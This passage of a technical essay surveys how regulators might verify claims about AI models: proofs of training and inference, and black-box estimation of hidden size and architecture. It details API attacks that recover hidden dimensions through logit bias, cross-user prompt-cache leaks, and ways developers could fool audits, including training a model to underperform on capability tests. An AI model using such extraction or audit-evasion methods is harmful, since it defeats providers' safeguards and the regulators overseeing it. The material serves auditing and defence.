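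The verifier still has to choose a tolerance, and a strict one can fail honest developers. Suliman and colleagues found that, with one combination of settings, honest results differed by up to 10^-6 between two types of chip. A verifier who allowed for that difference would also accept forgeries as close as the best ones that Thudi and colleagues made. On the same chip, those settings gave identical weights each time, so a verifier with the original hardware and software could require an exact match.

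These findings help only a verifier who has detailed records of the training, because someone with just the finished weights has no recorded steps to repeat. They also assume that the checkpoints are genuine, which may not hold in a real inspection. In the contest that Suliman and colleagues set up, the checkpoints are certainly genuine because the verifier carries out the original training, but a regulator would normally receive them from the developer.

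Training leaves some traces in finished weights, as the tests by Banaei and colleagues on OLMo 2 1B showed. These traces can make one training history much more likely than another. But a statistical test for particular documents establishes far less than the whole sequence of data, updates and phases.

### Does it matter which history was the real one?

Two models with identical weights and code behave identically, so asking how each was trained may seem pointless. Uncertainty about the training data might even reassure someone who worries that a model will leak their medical records. Thudi and colleagues suggest that if other data could have produced the same update, the update probably reveals little about any particular example.

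A novelist who objects to a developer's use of her book in training is objecting to what the developer did, even if the developer could have reached the same weights without the book. Similarly, to enforce a rule that prohibits a way of training, a regulator has to know how the model was actually trained.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim to unlearning only by showing that it ran a suitable algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. They consider cryptographic proofs of the computation promising but insufficient. A developer could train on the forbidden data, use the result to find substitute batches of permitted data, and then repeat the training steps with those batches. A proof that the second run used only permitted data would be correct, even though the developer needed the forbidden data to choose the batches. To rule this out, the verifier would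 also have to know where the data came from and how the developer selected it.

### A "proof of training" that proves a score

A recent cryptographic system shows how much easier it is to prove a result than the process behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents what its title calls a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. In earlier work, this term meant a proof that a committed model resulted from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset. The new system instead proves that a committed model achieves a certain score on texts an auditor has chosen.

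They left the training out because of the computation needed to prove it. To prove a single update, a developer has to prove that it ran the model on the batch, worked out each weight's contribution to the error and applied the update rule correctly. An earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one update for a network of 10 million parameters, and the work grows with every update. To prove a score, a developer has to prove only one run of the finished model on the test texts, however long the training lasted.

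The order of the steps is important:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of scores it will accept. The developer combines this rule with the model's architecture, which is public, into a fixed list of calculations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and returns the score, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it.
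5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts the claim if the score is in the agreed range.

The developer commits to the weights before seeing the texts so that it can't train the model on them and score well without the general ability the score is supposed to measure.

Liang and colleagues calculate that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false score would pass with a probability of only about 2^-127. That probability applies only to the score on the chosen texts. How well the score represents the model's performance on other texts still depends on the sample size, as it would without cryptography.

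The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, all for a single text of 512 tokens on one Nvidia A100 chip. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. For the smaller models, committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse the commitment in later audits.

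Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the results according to how often each model uses each operation, rather than by measuring complete proofs. For the larger model, they estimated some of the operation times from measurements at other sizes. A full audit would also need many more texts. If each of 6,600 questions took up its own 512-token text, the reported times for the smaller models would add up to between three and four and a half days on one chip. That is far more than one minute, but still practical because a developer could divide the work among many chips.

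A score can still provide some evidence about training. The developer can also commit to an earlier checkpoint and prove that the later one does better. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An improvement of that size would be good evidence that the developer had trained the model on similar text. It would not show which documents the developer used, how many updates the developer made or whether a reinforcement learning phase followed. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

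### When performance is also hard to verify

Sampling works only if the questions represent the use that the verifier cares about. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions in the test pool. Its accuracy on the pool will be 79%. Asking more questions from the same pool will make the verifier more confident in an estimate that is nine percentage points too high.

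The verifier can solve this problem by choosing new questions after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer sees the questions during the test and could train its next model on them, so the verifier needs a fresh set for every audit. Writing thousands of good questions is expensive if they require expert knowledge. A program could generate them more cheaply, but a developer that knew how the program worked could train on the same kinds of question.

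A test score also means little to users if the developer serves them a cheaper model than the one the verifier tested. Even if the model is the same, its score can be misleading if the test questions have a recognisable style, because the model can respond to them differently from ordinary requests. The model still has one input-output function, but the verifier has sampled inputs that don't represent ordinary use. A commitment doesn't prevent this, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

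The verifier could instead test the model on real users' requests, if it could access private conversations and find a way to grade the answers. That would help verify a claim about everyday accuracy. It would be much less useful for a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because few users would ask for anything that revealed it. And if the developer had trained the model to do badly on tests of that ability, as Erben and colleagues warn is possible, more questions of the same kind would not reveal the ability.

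## What can be learned about architecture from outside

A model's answers can't prove how large it is, but commercial interfaces often reveal more than text. Some return the probability the model assigned to each token, and anyone can measure how long a reply takes. Researchers have used this kind of information to estimate the hidden dimension, depth and parameter count of models they could not inspect. The hidden dimension, or width, is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (2,048 in OLMo 2 1B), and the depth is the number of layers.

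### How scores reveal the hidden dimension

At the output step, a language model turns the last token's list of numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here h contains d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. W is a table of weights with d columns and one row per token in the vocabulary, and z is the list of scores, which the model converts into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. Since 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores, the scores can't vary independently.

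Suppose that d is 2 and that the vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these scores:

| Prompt | h (hidden from outsiders) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider who saw only the scores could work out that the third row is twice the first minus the second. Any other prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows that can be combined to produce all the others. Here it is 2, the same as d.

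The argument works for a model of any size. Let H be a table with the h of each prompt as a column, so that the table of scores is Q = WH. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, and H has only d rows, so

rank(Q) ≤ d

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that the matrix of scores has rank d whenever W and H both do, which is very likely in practice. An outsider can therefore find d by collecting the scores for more than d prompts and measuring the rank of the resulting matrix.

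Interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead of raw scores. The provider computes them by subtracting the same number from every score for a given prompt, which can raise the rank by at most one. Rounding is a bigger problem, because tiny errors make every row slightly different from any combination of the others. The researchers therefore look at the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to it, and count those before a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the count was 2,047.

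Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden dimension of six open models and came within one of the true value for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Why the easy method stopped working

No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a "logit bias" to the scores of tokens they chose. This was enough to recover the rest. Let R be the likeliest token and i any other. If a user adds a large bias B to token i, both tokens appear among the top five, and their log-probabilities y give the original difference between their scores:

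z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

By repeating this with four new tokens at a time, the user can recover every score relative to R.

Carlini and colleagues used this method to measure the hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models. They found 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, for one or two dollars each. Measuring the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

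Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the count. The guess is reasonable, but a developer could contest it because it is about 500 below the measurement. Finlayson and colleagues also warn that width alone does not determine a model's parameter count. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model of the same width could have many more.

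OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues' work. OpenAI's help page still describes the bias setting, but a user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that since 3 March the setting has affected only which tokens are chosen, not the reported log-probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March 2024.

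Many providers don't report log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider to offer them, and only for a handful of models. OpenAI's documentation allows up to 20 alternatives per token, according to the survey of interfaces in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026).

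### NightVision: measuring width one token at a time

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, asked what an outsider could still learn from an interface that reports only the log-probability of the token the model picked. Their method, NightVision, doesn't need the bias setting.

The difficulty is that each request now fills in only one cell of the table of scores. One prompt might produce tokens A and C while another produces B and D, and an outsider can't tell whether one row is a combination of others if they have no columns in common. NightVision therefore looks for a "common set" of tokens that appear at least once in response to every prompt it keeps:

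1. The program searches for prompts that leave the model very unsure what comes next. It tries random strings of emoji, Braille, Arabic letters and other characters, then changes the best ones a character at a time.
2. It sends each prompt many times and records each token with its log-probability. It sets the "temperature", which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, to 2, the highest value most interfaces allow.
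3. It arranges the results in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. It repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of empty cells until no gaps remain.
4. It analyses the complete table that is left to estimate d.

The choice of prompts matters more than the temperature. In one example, a poor prompt left 34% of the probability on the 100 most likely tokens even at the higher temperature, compared with 14% for a good prompt. The final table needs more columns than the model's hidden dimension, so if that dimension is 4,096, the program has to find more than 4,096 tokens that all the remaining prompts share.

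The last step is also harder than it was in 2024. The singular values fall abruptly at d when the score tables are nearly complete, but the corresponding values in NightVision's tables decline smoothly. The program therefore finds where the curve bends most sharply within a certain region and rounds the result to a multiple of 128, since developers tend to choose multiples of 128.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and 12 were within 10%. The average error for mixture-of-experts models was 9%, perhaps because each token passes through fewer parameters, so the table reaches its full rank sooner. The errors for the hardest dense models were between 49% and 64%. For one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest number of requests did not reveal enough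 of the table's rank, and in such cases the method can only give a lower bound on the hidden dimension.

These results took between 10^11 and 10^12 tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10^11. At one dollar per million tokens, the median test would cost $400,000. The largest tests used up to a million samples per prompt, so 20,000 prompts would require up to 20 billion requests. To estimate width to within 30%, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method, which suggests that the restrictions made the measurement much more expensive but not impossible.

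### Depth and size from response times

NightVision estimates depth from the time a model takes to read a long prompt. In an attention step, the model compares each token with the others, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. It also grows with the hidden dimension, and the model repeats it in every layer. Ellis and colleagues approximate the time to the first token of the reply as

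T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt in tokens and d the hidden dimension. The constants α and β absorb everything else, including the speed of the hardware. The researchers find them by timing open models whose sizes they already know. They then time the hidden model on prompts of different lengths, insert the estimate of d and solve for L. This takes only about 10 million tokens.

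To estimate the number of parameters, they assume that the model is built like Meta's Llama models. With the default proportions, which come from Llama 3 8B, their formula is approximately

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A model with 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 would have about 1 billion parameters in its input and output tables and 7 billion in its layers.

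Errors in one estimate carry over into the next. If the estimate of d is 20% too low, the timing formula makes L 25% too high, and the term Ld² is 20% too low.

Even with the true hidden dimension, NightVision's estimates of depth and parameter count were each off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. With its own estimate of the hidden dimension, the average error in parameter count was about 65%. Some estimates were much better, such as those for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which were off by about 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count given the true hidden dimension. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100% because reading the prompt no longer accounted for most of the response time.

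The conditions were also favourable, because Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves. A commercial provider may use faster chips, divide the work among several of them or make users wait in a queue, and an outsider can't easily separate these effects from the effect of depth. Models from the Qwen 3.5 family took a different amount of time than other models with the same values of L, ℓ and d, so it would help to know which family a hidden model belongs to. Ellis and colleagues have not tested the timing method on commercial mixture-of-experts services. The default formula assumes one ordinary feed-forward block per layer, so it would leave out most of the experts in an unfamiliar mixture-of-experts model.

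### Size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from what it knows, using only its written answers. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened the way it can work out the answer to a reasoning problem, so if it answers many such factual questions correctly without looking them up, it must have stored the facts in its weights. Earlier research suggests models can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

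Li estimated the sizes of closed models from how well they answered questions about facts of varying obscurity. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and removed 89 that turned out to be faulty or ambiguous. Some ask for the year an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. He tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. He then used this relationship to convert the closed models' scores into size estimates.

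Ordinary benchmarks are less suitable because smaller models keep getting better at them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores for models of a given size rose by about two percentage points a month. On Li's questions, the rise was too small to distinguish from zero, so a calibration based on older open models may remain useful for newer closed ones.

To test the method, Li estimated the size of each open model using only the other 92. The typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction range runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The true range may be wider because only two of the calibration models had more than a trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models,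 the score correlates more closely with total parameters than with parameters used per token.

Li describes the result as a lower bound on size, because a model can store fewer facts than its capacity allows but not more. This is right in principle, but storage capacity alone gives only a tiny bound. A founding year contains about 9 bits once the plausible range is known. If all 1,400 answers contained that much, a few thousand parameters could hold them. The much larger estimates come from comparing the model's score with other models' scores, and they can be too high. This comparison put Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size.

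Estimates of a model's size can also be far too low when the model declines to answer. Li gives no credit for refusals, and his estimates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. He attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not smaller models. Llama 4 Scout, whose size is known, has 109 billion parameters but was estimated at 18 billion. A developer could make its model look smaller by training it to say "I don't know" more often.

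### A model's type from cached prompts

Response times can also reveal what kind of transformer a model is. Many services use prompt caching, which saves the calculations for a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, making the second reply faster. This works for prompts with different endings only if the model is "decoder-only", meaning that the calculations for each token don't depend on later tokens. In an encoder, the calculations for each token depend on the whole text, so a different ending changes the calculations for the beginning too.

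Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such speed-ups at 17 providers. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, then prompts that repeated the first 95% of an earlier one but ended differently. They timed 250 replies to the partly repeated prompts and 250 replies to completely new ones. They counted a difference in timing as evidence of caching only if one that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

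"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reported caching at eight providers. One of the models was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Almost all chat models are decoder-only, but some embedding models are not, and OpenAI had not said whether this one was. The speed-up from caching was good evidence that it was decoder-only. The absence of a speed-up would not have settled the question, because a provider may not use caching.

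Seven providers shared a cache of saved prompts between users, so an attacker could in principle discover what someone else had recently asked. Gu and colleagues warned the providers, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations. Ending this sharing protects other users' prompts but does not necessarily hide the model's type, since a single user can run the same test with two prompts of their own.

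### What a regulator could conclude

Outside estimates are more useful for catching a large misstatement than for confirming a claim. Suppose a developer says its model has at most 100 billion parameters, and it has exactly 100 billion. With an error of 65%, the average in NightVision's tests, the estimate would be 35 or 165 billion. Li's 90% range would allow estimates from about 31 to 320 billion. A regulator could reasonably ask questions if the estimate were 500 billion. But an estimate of 90 billion would only weakly support the claim, because a model with 200 billion parameters could easily produce it.

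The table shows what a regulator could do with the methods above, assuming that the provider has not tampered with the evidence.

| Developer's claim | Could outside evidence contradict it? |
|---|---|
| "The hidden dimension is 2,048." | Yes, if the interface allows users to recover full scores and their rank is much higher |
| "It has at most 100 billion parameters." | Only if the true number is several times larger |
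| "Training took fewer than 10^25 operations." | Only indirectly, by casting doubt on the stated size |
| "This embedding model is an encoder." | Yes, if prompts with the same beginning but different endings get faster replies |
| "The model is dense." | No. Wide knowledge and fast replies might suggest a mixture of experts, but so might faster chips |
| "Each layer has 16 attention heads." | No |
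| "It was trained from scratch, with no reinforcement learning." | No |

The European compute threshold of 10^25 operations illustrates the indirect case. Suppose a developer declares 20 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens for a dense model. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 1.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. With the same number of tokens, the model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach it. If Li's method estimated 111 billion, its range would run from about 35 to 355 billion and exclude the declared 20 billion. The regulator would then have a reason to demand the weights or the training records, but it would not have shown that the developer crossed the threshold, because the number of tokens also comes from the developer and a score on factual questions can't confirm it.

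False alarms are likely if the regulator tests many models. Even if Li's ranges were perfectly calibrated, about one honest developer in ten would report a figure outside them. The calibration also depends on closed models resembling open ones. The largest model in NightVision's tests had 30 billion parameters, so its accuracy on a model with a trillion is unknown. An estimate is therefore better suited to deciding whom to inspect than to justifying a fine.

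A provider could also easily distort several of these measurements. Carlini and colleagues show how to add dimensions to the output step and fill them with random noise, which made GPT-2 Small, with its 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. A developer trying to stay below a size limit would instead want its model to look smaller. It could run the model on faster chips than the calibration assumes, or have the interface report log-probabilities calculated by a smaller model. A regulator might detect the substituted log-probabilities by checking whether tokens appear as often as the reported probabilities imply, but small differences would take many requests to detect.

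### A leak or an audit tool?

Carlini and colleagues treat recovering a model's hidden dimension as theft that providers should be able to prevent. They obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights, deleted the data afterwards and proposed defences. Competitors could use the hidden dimension to help guess a model's size. The same method also recovers the output layer's weights in a scrambled form, which might make other attacks easier. However, Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of the model.

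Finlayson and colleagues prefer that providers keep the leak, which they call a feature. They argue that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model or improve its own, and that access to the scores helps customers notice when a provider has changed a model without telling them.

I think Finlayson and colleagues are right about the value of the scores, but a regulator doesn't need them to be public.

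When the AI Office evaluates a model, it can already request access through an API, and it could ask for a version that returns the full list of scores for each prompt. Measuring the model's width would then take a few thousand prompts instead of billions of requests, and competitors would learn nothing. But the developer would still control the scores returned, so the AI Office would also need proof that the committed weights had produced them.

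## Proving a secret model's architecture and tying the proof to the deployed model

A regulator can't tell from a developer's list of scores which model produced them. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer can show that a committed file of weights, used in a stated network, gave a certain output for a certain input, while keeping the weights secret. This can establish part of a claim about architecture. To learn anything about the model that users get, the regulator also needs evidence that the servers run the proven model.

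### One run, step by step

Network A from the earlier example, which computes r(x) + r(−x), is small enough to show the whole procedure. It has four weights: w1 = 1 and w2 = −1 before the hidden layer, and v1 = 1 and v2 = 1 after it. Suppose the developer wants to keep these weights secret.

1. The developer writes the architecture as a circuit, a fixed list of equations with blanks for the numbers: h1 = w1·x, h2 = w2·x, g1 = r(h1), g2 = r(h2) and y = v1·g1 + v2·g2.
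2. The developer commits to the four weights.
3. The verifier chooses an input, say x = −3. The developer runs the network and records every intermediate value: h1 = −3, h2 = 3, g1 = 0, g2 = 3. The output y is 3.
4. The developer sends the output with a proof that it knows hidden values that satisfy all five equations, and that the weights among them are the committed ones.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the equations, the commitment, the input and the output.

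The ezkl software that South and colleagues used automates this. It converts a model file in a common format into a circuit and produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. Each proof contains a hash of the weights, so a verifier can tell whether two proofs concern the same file.

A language model's circuit contains billions of multiplications, and checking them one by one would take about as much computation as running the model. Random checks take much less. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying table U by table V gives table T. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers s and check that U(Vs) = Ts. For tables of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute UV. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and s is uniformly random, a false claim passes with probability at most 1/p.

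In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can't see the tables. The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, the sumcheck protocol. In a series of short rounds, the verifier sends random numbers and the prover replies, until the claim about the whole product is reduced to one value computed from each table. The prover then opens its commitments to those values. Functions such as r don't fit this protocol, so the developer publishes a table of allowed input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

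Arithmetic modulo a prime can also introduce errors. A sum large enough to reach the prime wraps round, as hours do at twelve, and can make a false equation look true. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion for speed and proves that no quantity in the circuit can reach it.

### What the proof shows about architecture

If the circuit is public, the verifier can read the architecture from it. For example, Solberg wrote circuits for two Alibaba models of similar size. The circuit for Qwen2.5-32B has 64 dense layers, while the one for Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, each with a router that sends every token to 8 of 128 expert blocks.

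But the proof shows only that the committed weights give this output in this circuit, not that the server ran the circuit. Network B has an extra layer and always gives the same answers as network A. A developer whose servers ran network B could commit to network A's weights and produce a valid proof for every answer its users received. The proofs would show only that a network with one hidden layer can give those answers.

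The verifier also has to make sure that the proof depends on the committed weights. When Xia and colleagues changed the weights in the version of the zkLLM proof software they tested, the verifier still accepted the proof. They describe this as a limitation of that code. Solberg warns that the server must never supply the hash of the circuit's tables and constants, because a server that chose the tables could change what the network computes.

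### Why "at most" is informative and "at least" is not

Consider a feed-forward step of the form

y = V r(Ux)

where x is a list of d numbers, U has a row for each hidden unit and V has a column for each hidden unit. A developer can pad it with k idle units by giving U any k new rows and V k new columns of zeros, which adds 2dk parameters. If a model with 1 billion parameters had 16 layers of this form and d were 2,048, about 1.5 million idle units per layer would bring it to 100 billion parameters. The developer could then truthfully prove that the circuit had 100 billion parameters, although the model would be no better than before.

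Banning columns of zeros wouldn't help, because the developer could add the units in identical pairs whose outputs cancel, so that no single weight looked idle. Xia and colleagues list this as an open problem and cite the Hollow-LLM attack, in which the weights fit a large architecture but reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proofs still verify. Padding would save the provider little if it had to prove every answer, since each proof would have to cover a run of the full-size circuit. It could be profitable if the provider had to prove only one answer in a hundred.

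To prove an upper limit, by contrast, such as "at most 100 billion parameters", a developer has to produce a network within that limit that gives the right answers. If its real model has 400 billion parameters, it needs a second model within the limit that matches the real one on whatever inputs the verifier chooses. Even then, the regulator learns that 100 billion parameters are enough for the behaviour it observed.

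This works only if the developer commits to the weights before seeing the inputs. The limit must also cover the circuit's tables and constants, since a developer could store information there instead of in the weights. And the verifier has to know the whole input. Otherwise, the developer could have a large model write the answer, put it in a hidden prompt, and have the small model copy it. The proof that the small model produced the answer would still be valid. Solberg avoids this by having the client check the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, and reject any proof about a sequence whose beginning is hidden.

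The asymmetry suits regulators, who mostly use size limits to decide which models are exempt from stricter rules. It is less helpful to customers who pay for a large model and want to know that they are getting one. These customers would do better to ask for proof that their answers came from the same committed file that got a certain score on an independent test.

### Hiding the architecture as well

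Many developers treat the architecture itself as a trade secret, but South and colleagues acknowledge that proofs made with ezkl implicitly reveal the general type of network, for example whether it is a transformer.

To keep the architecture secret, a developer can make it part of the hidden data. The circuit then represents a general-purpose machine that reads a committed description of the model and carries out the operations it lists. The developer proves three things together: that the description matches its commitment, that the model it describes has a stated property (such as having at most 100 billion parameters), and that following the description with the committed weights gives the output. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a machine of this kind for checking training. The description stays private, and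 the developer fixes it in advance by publishing a hash.

The verifier learns much less from such a proof than from a public circuit, so the property being proved needs careful wording. For example, a rule might define a dense model as one whose description contains no routing operation. A developer could satisfy this rule and still get the effect of a router by running every expert block and multiplying most of the results by zero. That program would use all its weights on every token, so it would also count as dense under the definition used so far. The regulator would have to decide whether to accept such a model as dense.

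A general-purpose machine is also likely to be slower than a circuit built for one model, and the length of the proof can reveal the model's size. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes hiding the number of layers, the width, the number format and whether the model is a mixture of experts by fitting models within public size limits and using proofs of a fixed length. The existing version for dense models still reveals their rough dimensions, and hiding the kind of architecture remains future work. A public size limit may not be much of a drawback here, since regulators want to establish facts of that sort.

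### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

The models on which researchers have demonstrated these proofs have quickly grown larger. The table lists two systems from 2024 and two from 2026. Anthropic built FlashProve, and Solberg describes it as concurrent work.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one prediction | Yes | South and colleagues |
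| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one A100 chip | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, dense | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token | About 111 tokens per second on one H100 | Yes | Solberg |

Proving takes about 0.39 seconds per token for zkLLM, 0.023 for Sable and 0.009 for FlashProve, although the systems differ in hardware, text length and level of security. Memory was the main constraint for ezkl, whose proving key for nanoGPT took up 219 gigabytes.

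The FlashProve figure is easy to misread because, by default, a proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that follows. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but its criterion is looser than requiring each token to be the model's most likely choice. Sable's proofs cover every token of the reply and the rule for when to stop, so a provider can't cut an answer short without detection.

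However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights, so the current version is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. The proofs are also large. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and according to Song, FlashProve takes about 72 times as long as a fast commercial setup needs to read a prompt. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which would come to $64,000 a day for a service with a million such requests a day.

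Published times may also be hard to reproduce. Xia and colleagues ran a public version of zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 2,048 tokens, in 47.8 seconds. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, almost twice the time zkLLM's developers reported for a 13-billion-parameter model. The two tests used different chips, code and security settings, so the result does not directly refute the published time. Xia and colleagues also tested another system, DeepProve, which failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration they tried and needed up to 260 gigabytes of main memory for a 270-million-parameter model. They found that memory often ran out before slow data transfer became a problem.

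### The fixed-point gap

Nearly all these proofs cover a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, but providers usually serve models in floating point, which stores each number as a few significant digits and an exponent. Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 is 1,000 if a computer adds from left to right, because rounding removes each 4. It is 1,010 if the computer adds the two 4s first. The order a chip uses can change with the number of requests it handles at once.

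A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Developers of proof systems therefore round the model's weights and intermediate values to whole numbers on a fixed scale, and prove the rounded model's calculation. The rounded model behaves similarly to the original but not identically. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the most likely next token in Solberg's rounded copy of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Rounded copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. For FlashProve, the most likely token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

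A single different token can change every token after it, so even an honest provider that serves the floating-point model will often be unable to prove a long answer with the whole-number copy.

The gap matters less for a claim about architecture, because the copy has the same layers and sizes as the original. But the verifier still has to know that the copy was made from the right model. If the weights are open, anyone can check this by running Solberg's conversion program and comparing the result. If the weights are secret, a developer could commit to a whole-number version of a different, smaller model, so the developer would also have to prove that it did the conversion correctly.

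The simplest remedy is for the provider to serve the whole-number version and accept the loss of accuracy, as Solberg intends. Alternatively, a proof could cover the floating-point operations exactly as the chip performed them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose this for training and estimate that a proof of concept would take about three years. They regard the difference between the whole-number and floating-point versions as acceptable for single model runs, but not for training, where the aim is to prove that the chip performed a specific sequence of operations.

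Song instead proves that the served model's own floating-point results are close enough to a reference calculation. The provider's software records intermediate values as it answers. The proof checks randomly chosen steps, allowing each result to differ from the reference only by as much as rounding could explain. In tests on five models, the check rejected none of about 1.85 million honest matrix calculations.

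Any tolerance gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat. For instance, it could skip tokens with almost no attention weight, since this changes the result by no more than rounding does. Song measured how much computing a provider could save this way on a 4-billion-parameter model if it knew in advance which tokens to skip. When the proof checked only the outputs of each attention step, the saving was 12–15% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for prompts of 16,000 to 32,000. Checking one more recorded number per step reduced the savings to 6–8% and 19–37%.

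The random sampling leaves a larger gap. At the default settings, a provider can do almost half of the computation wrongly, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, and still pass. If at least half of the steps in a group are bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss them is at most 2^-105. Even with 2^64 attempts, the provider would have little chance of passing. Song considers smaller violations outside the guarantee at these settings. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would require more than six times as many samples.

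### Proving only some of the answers

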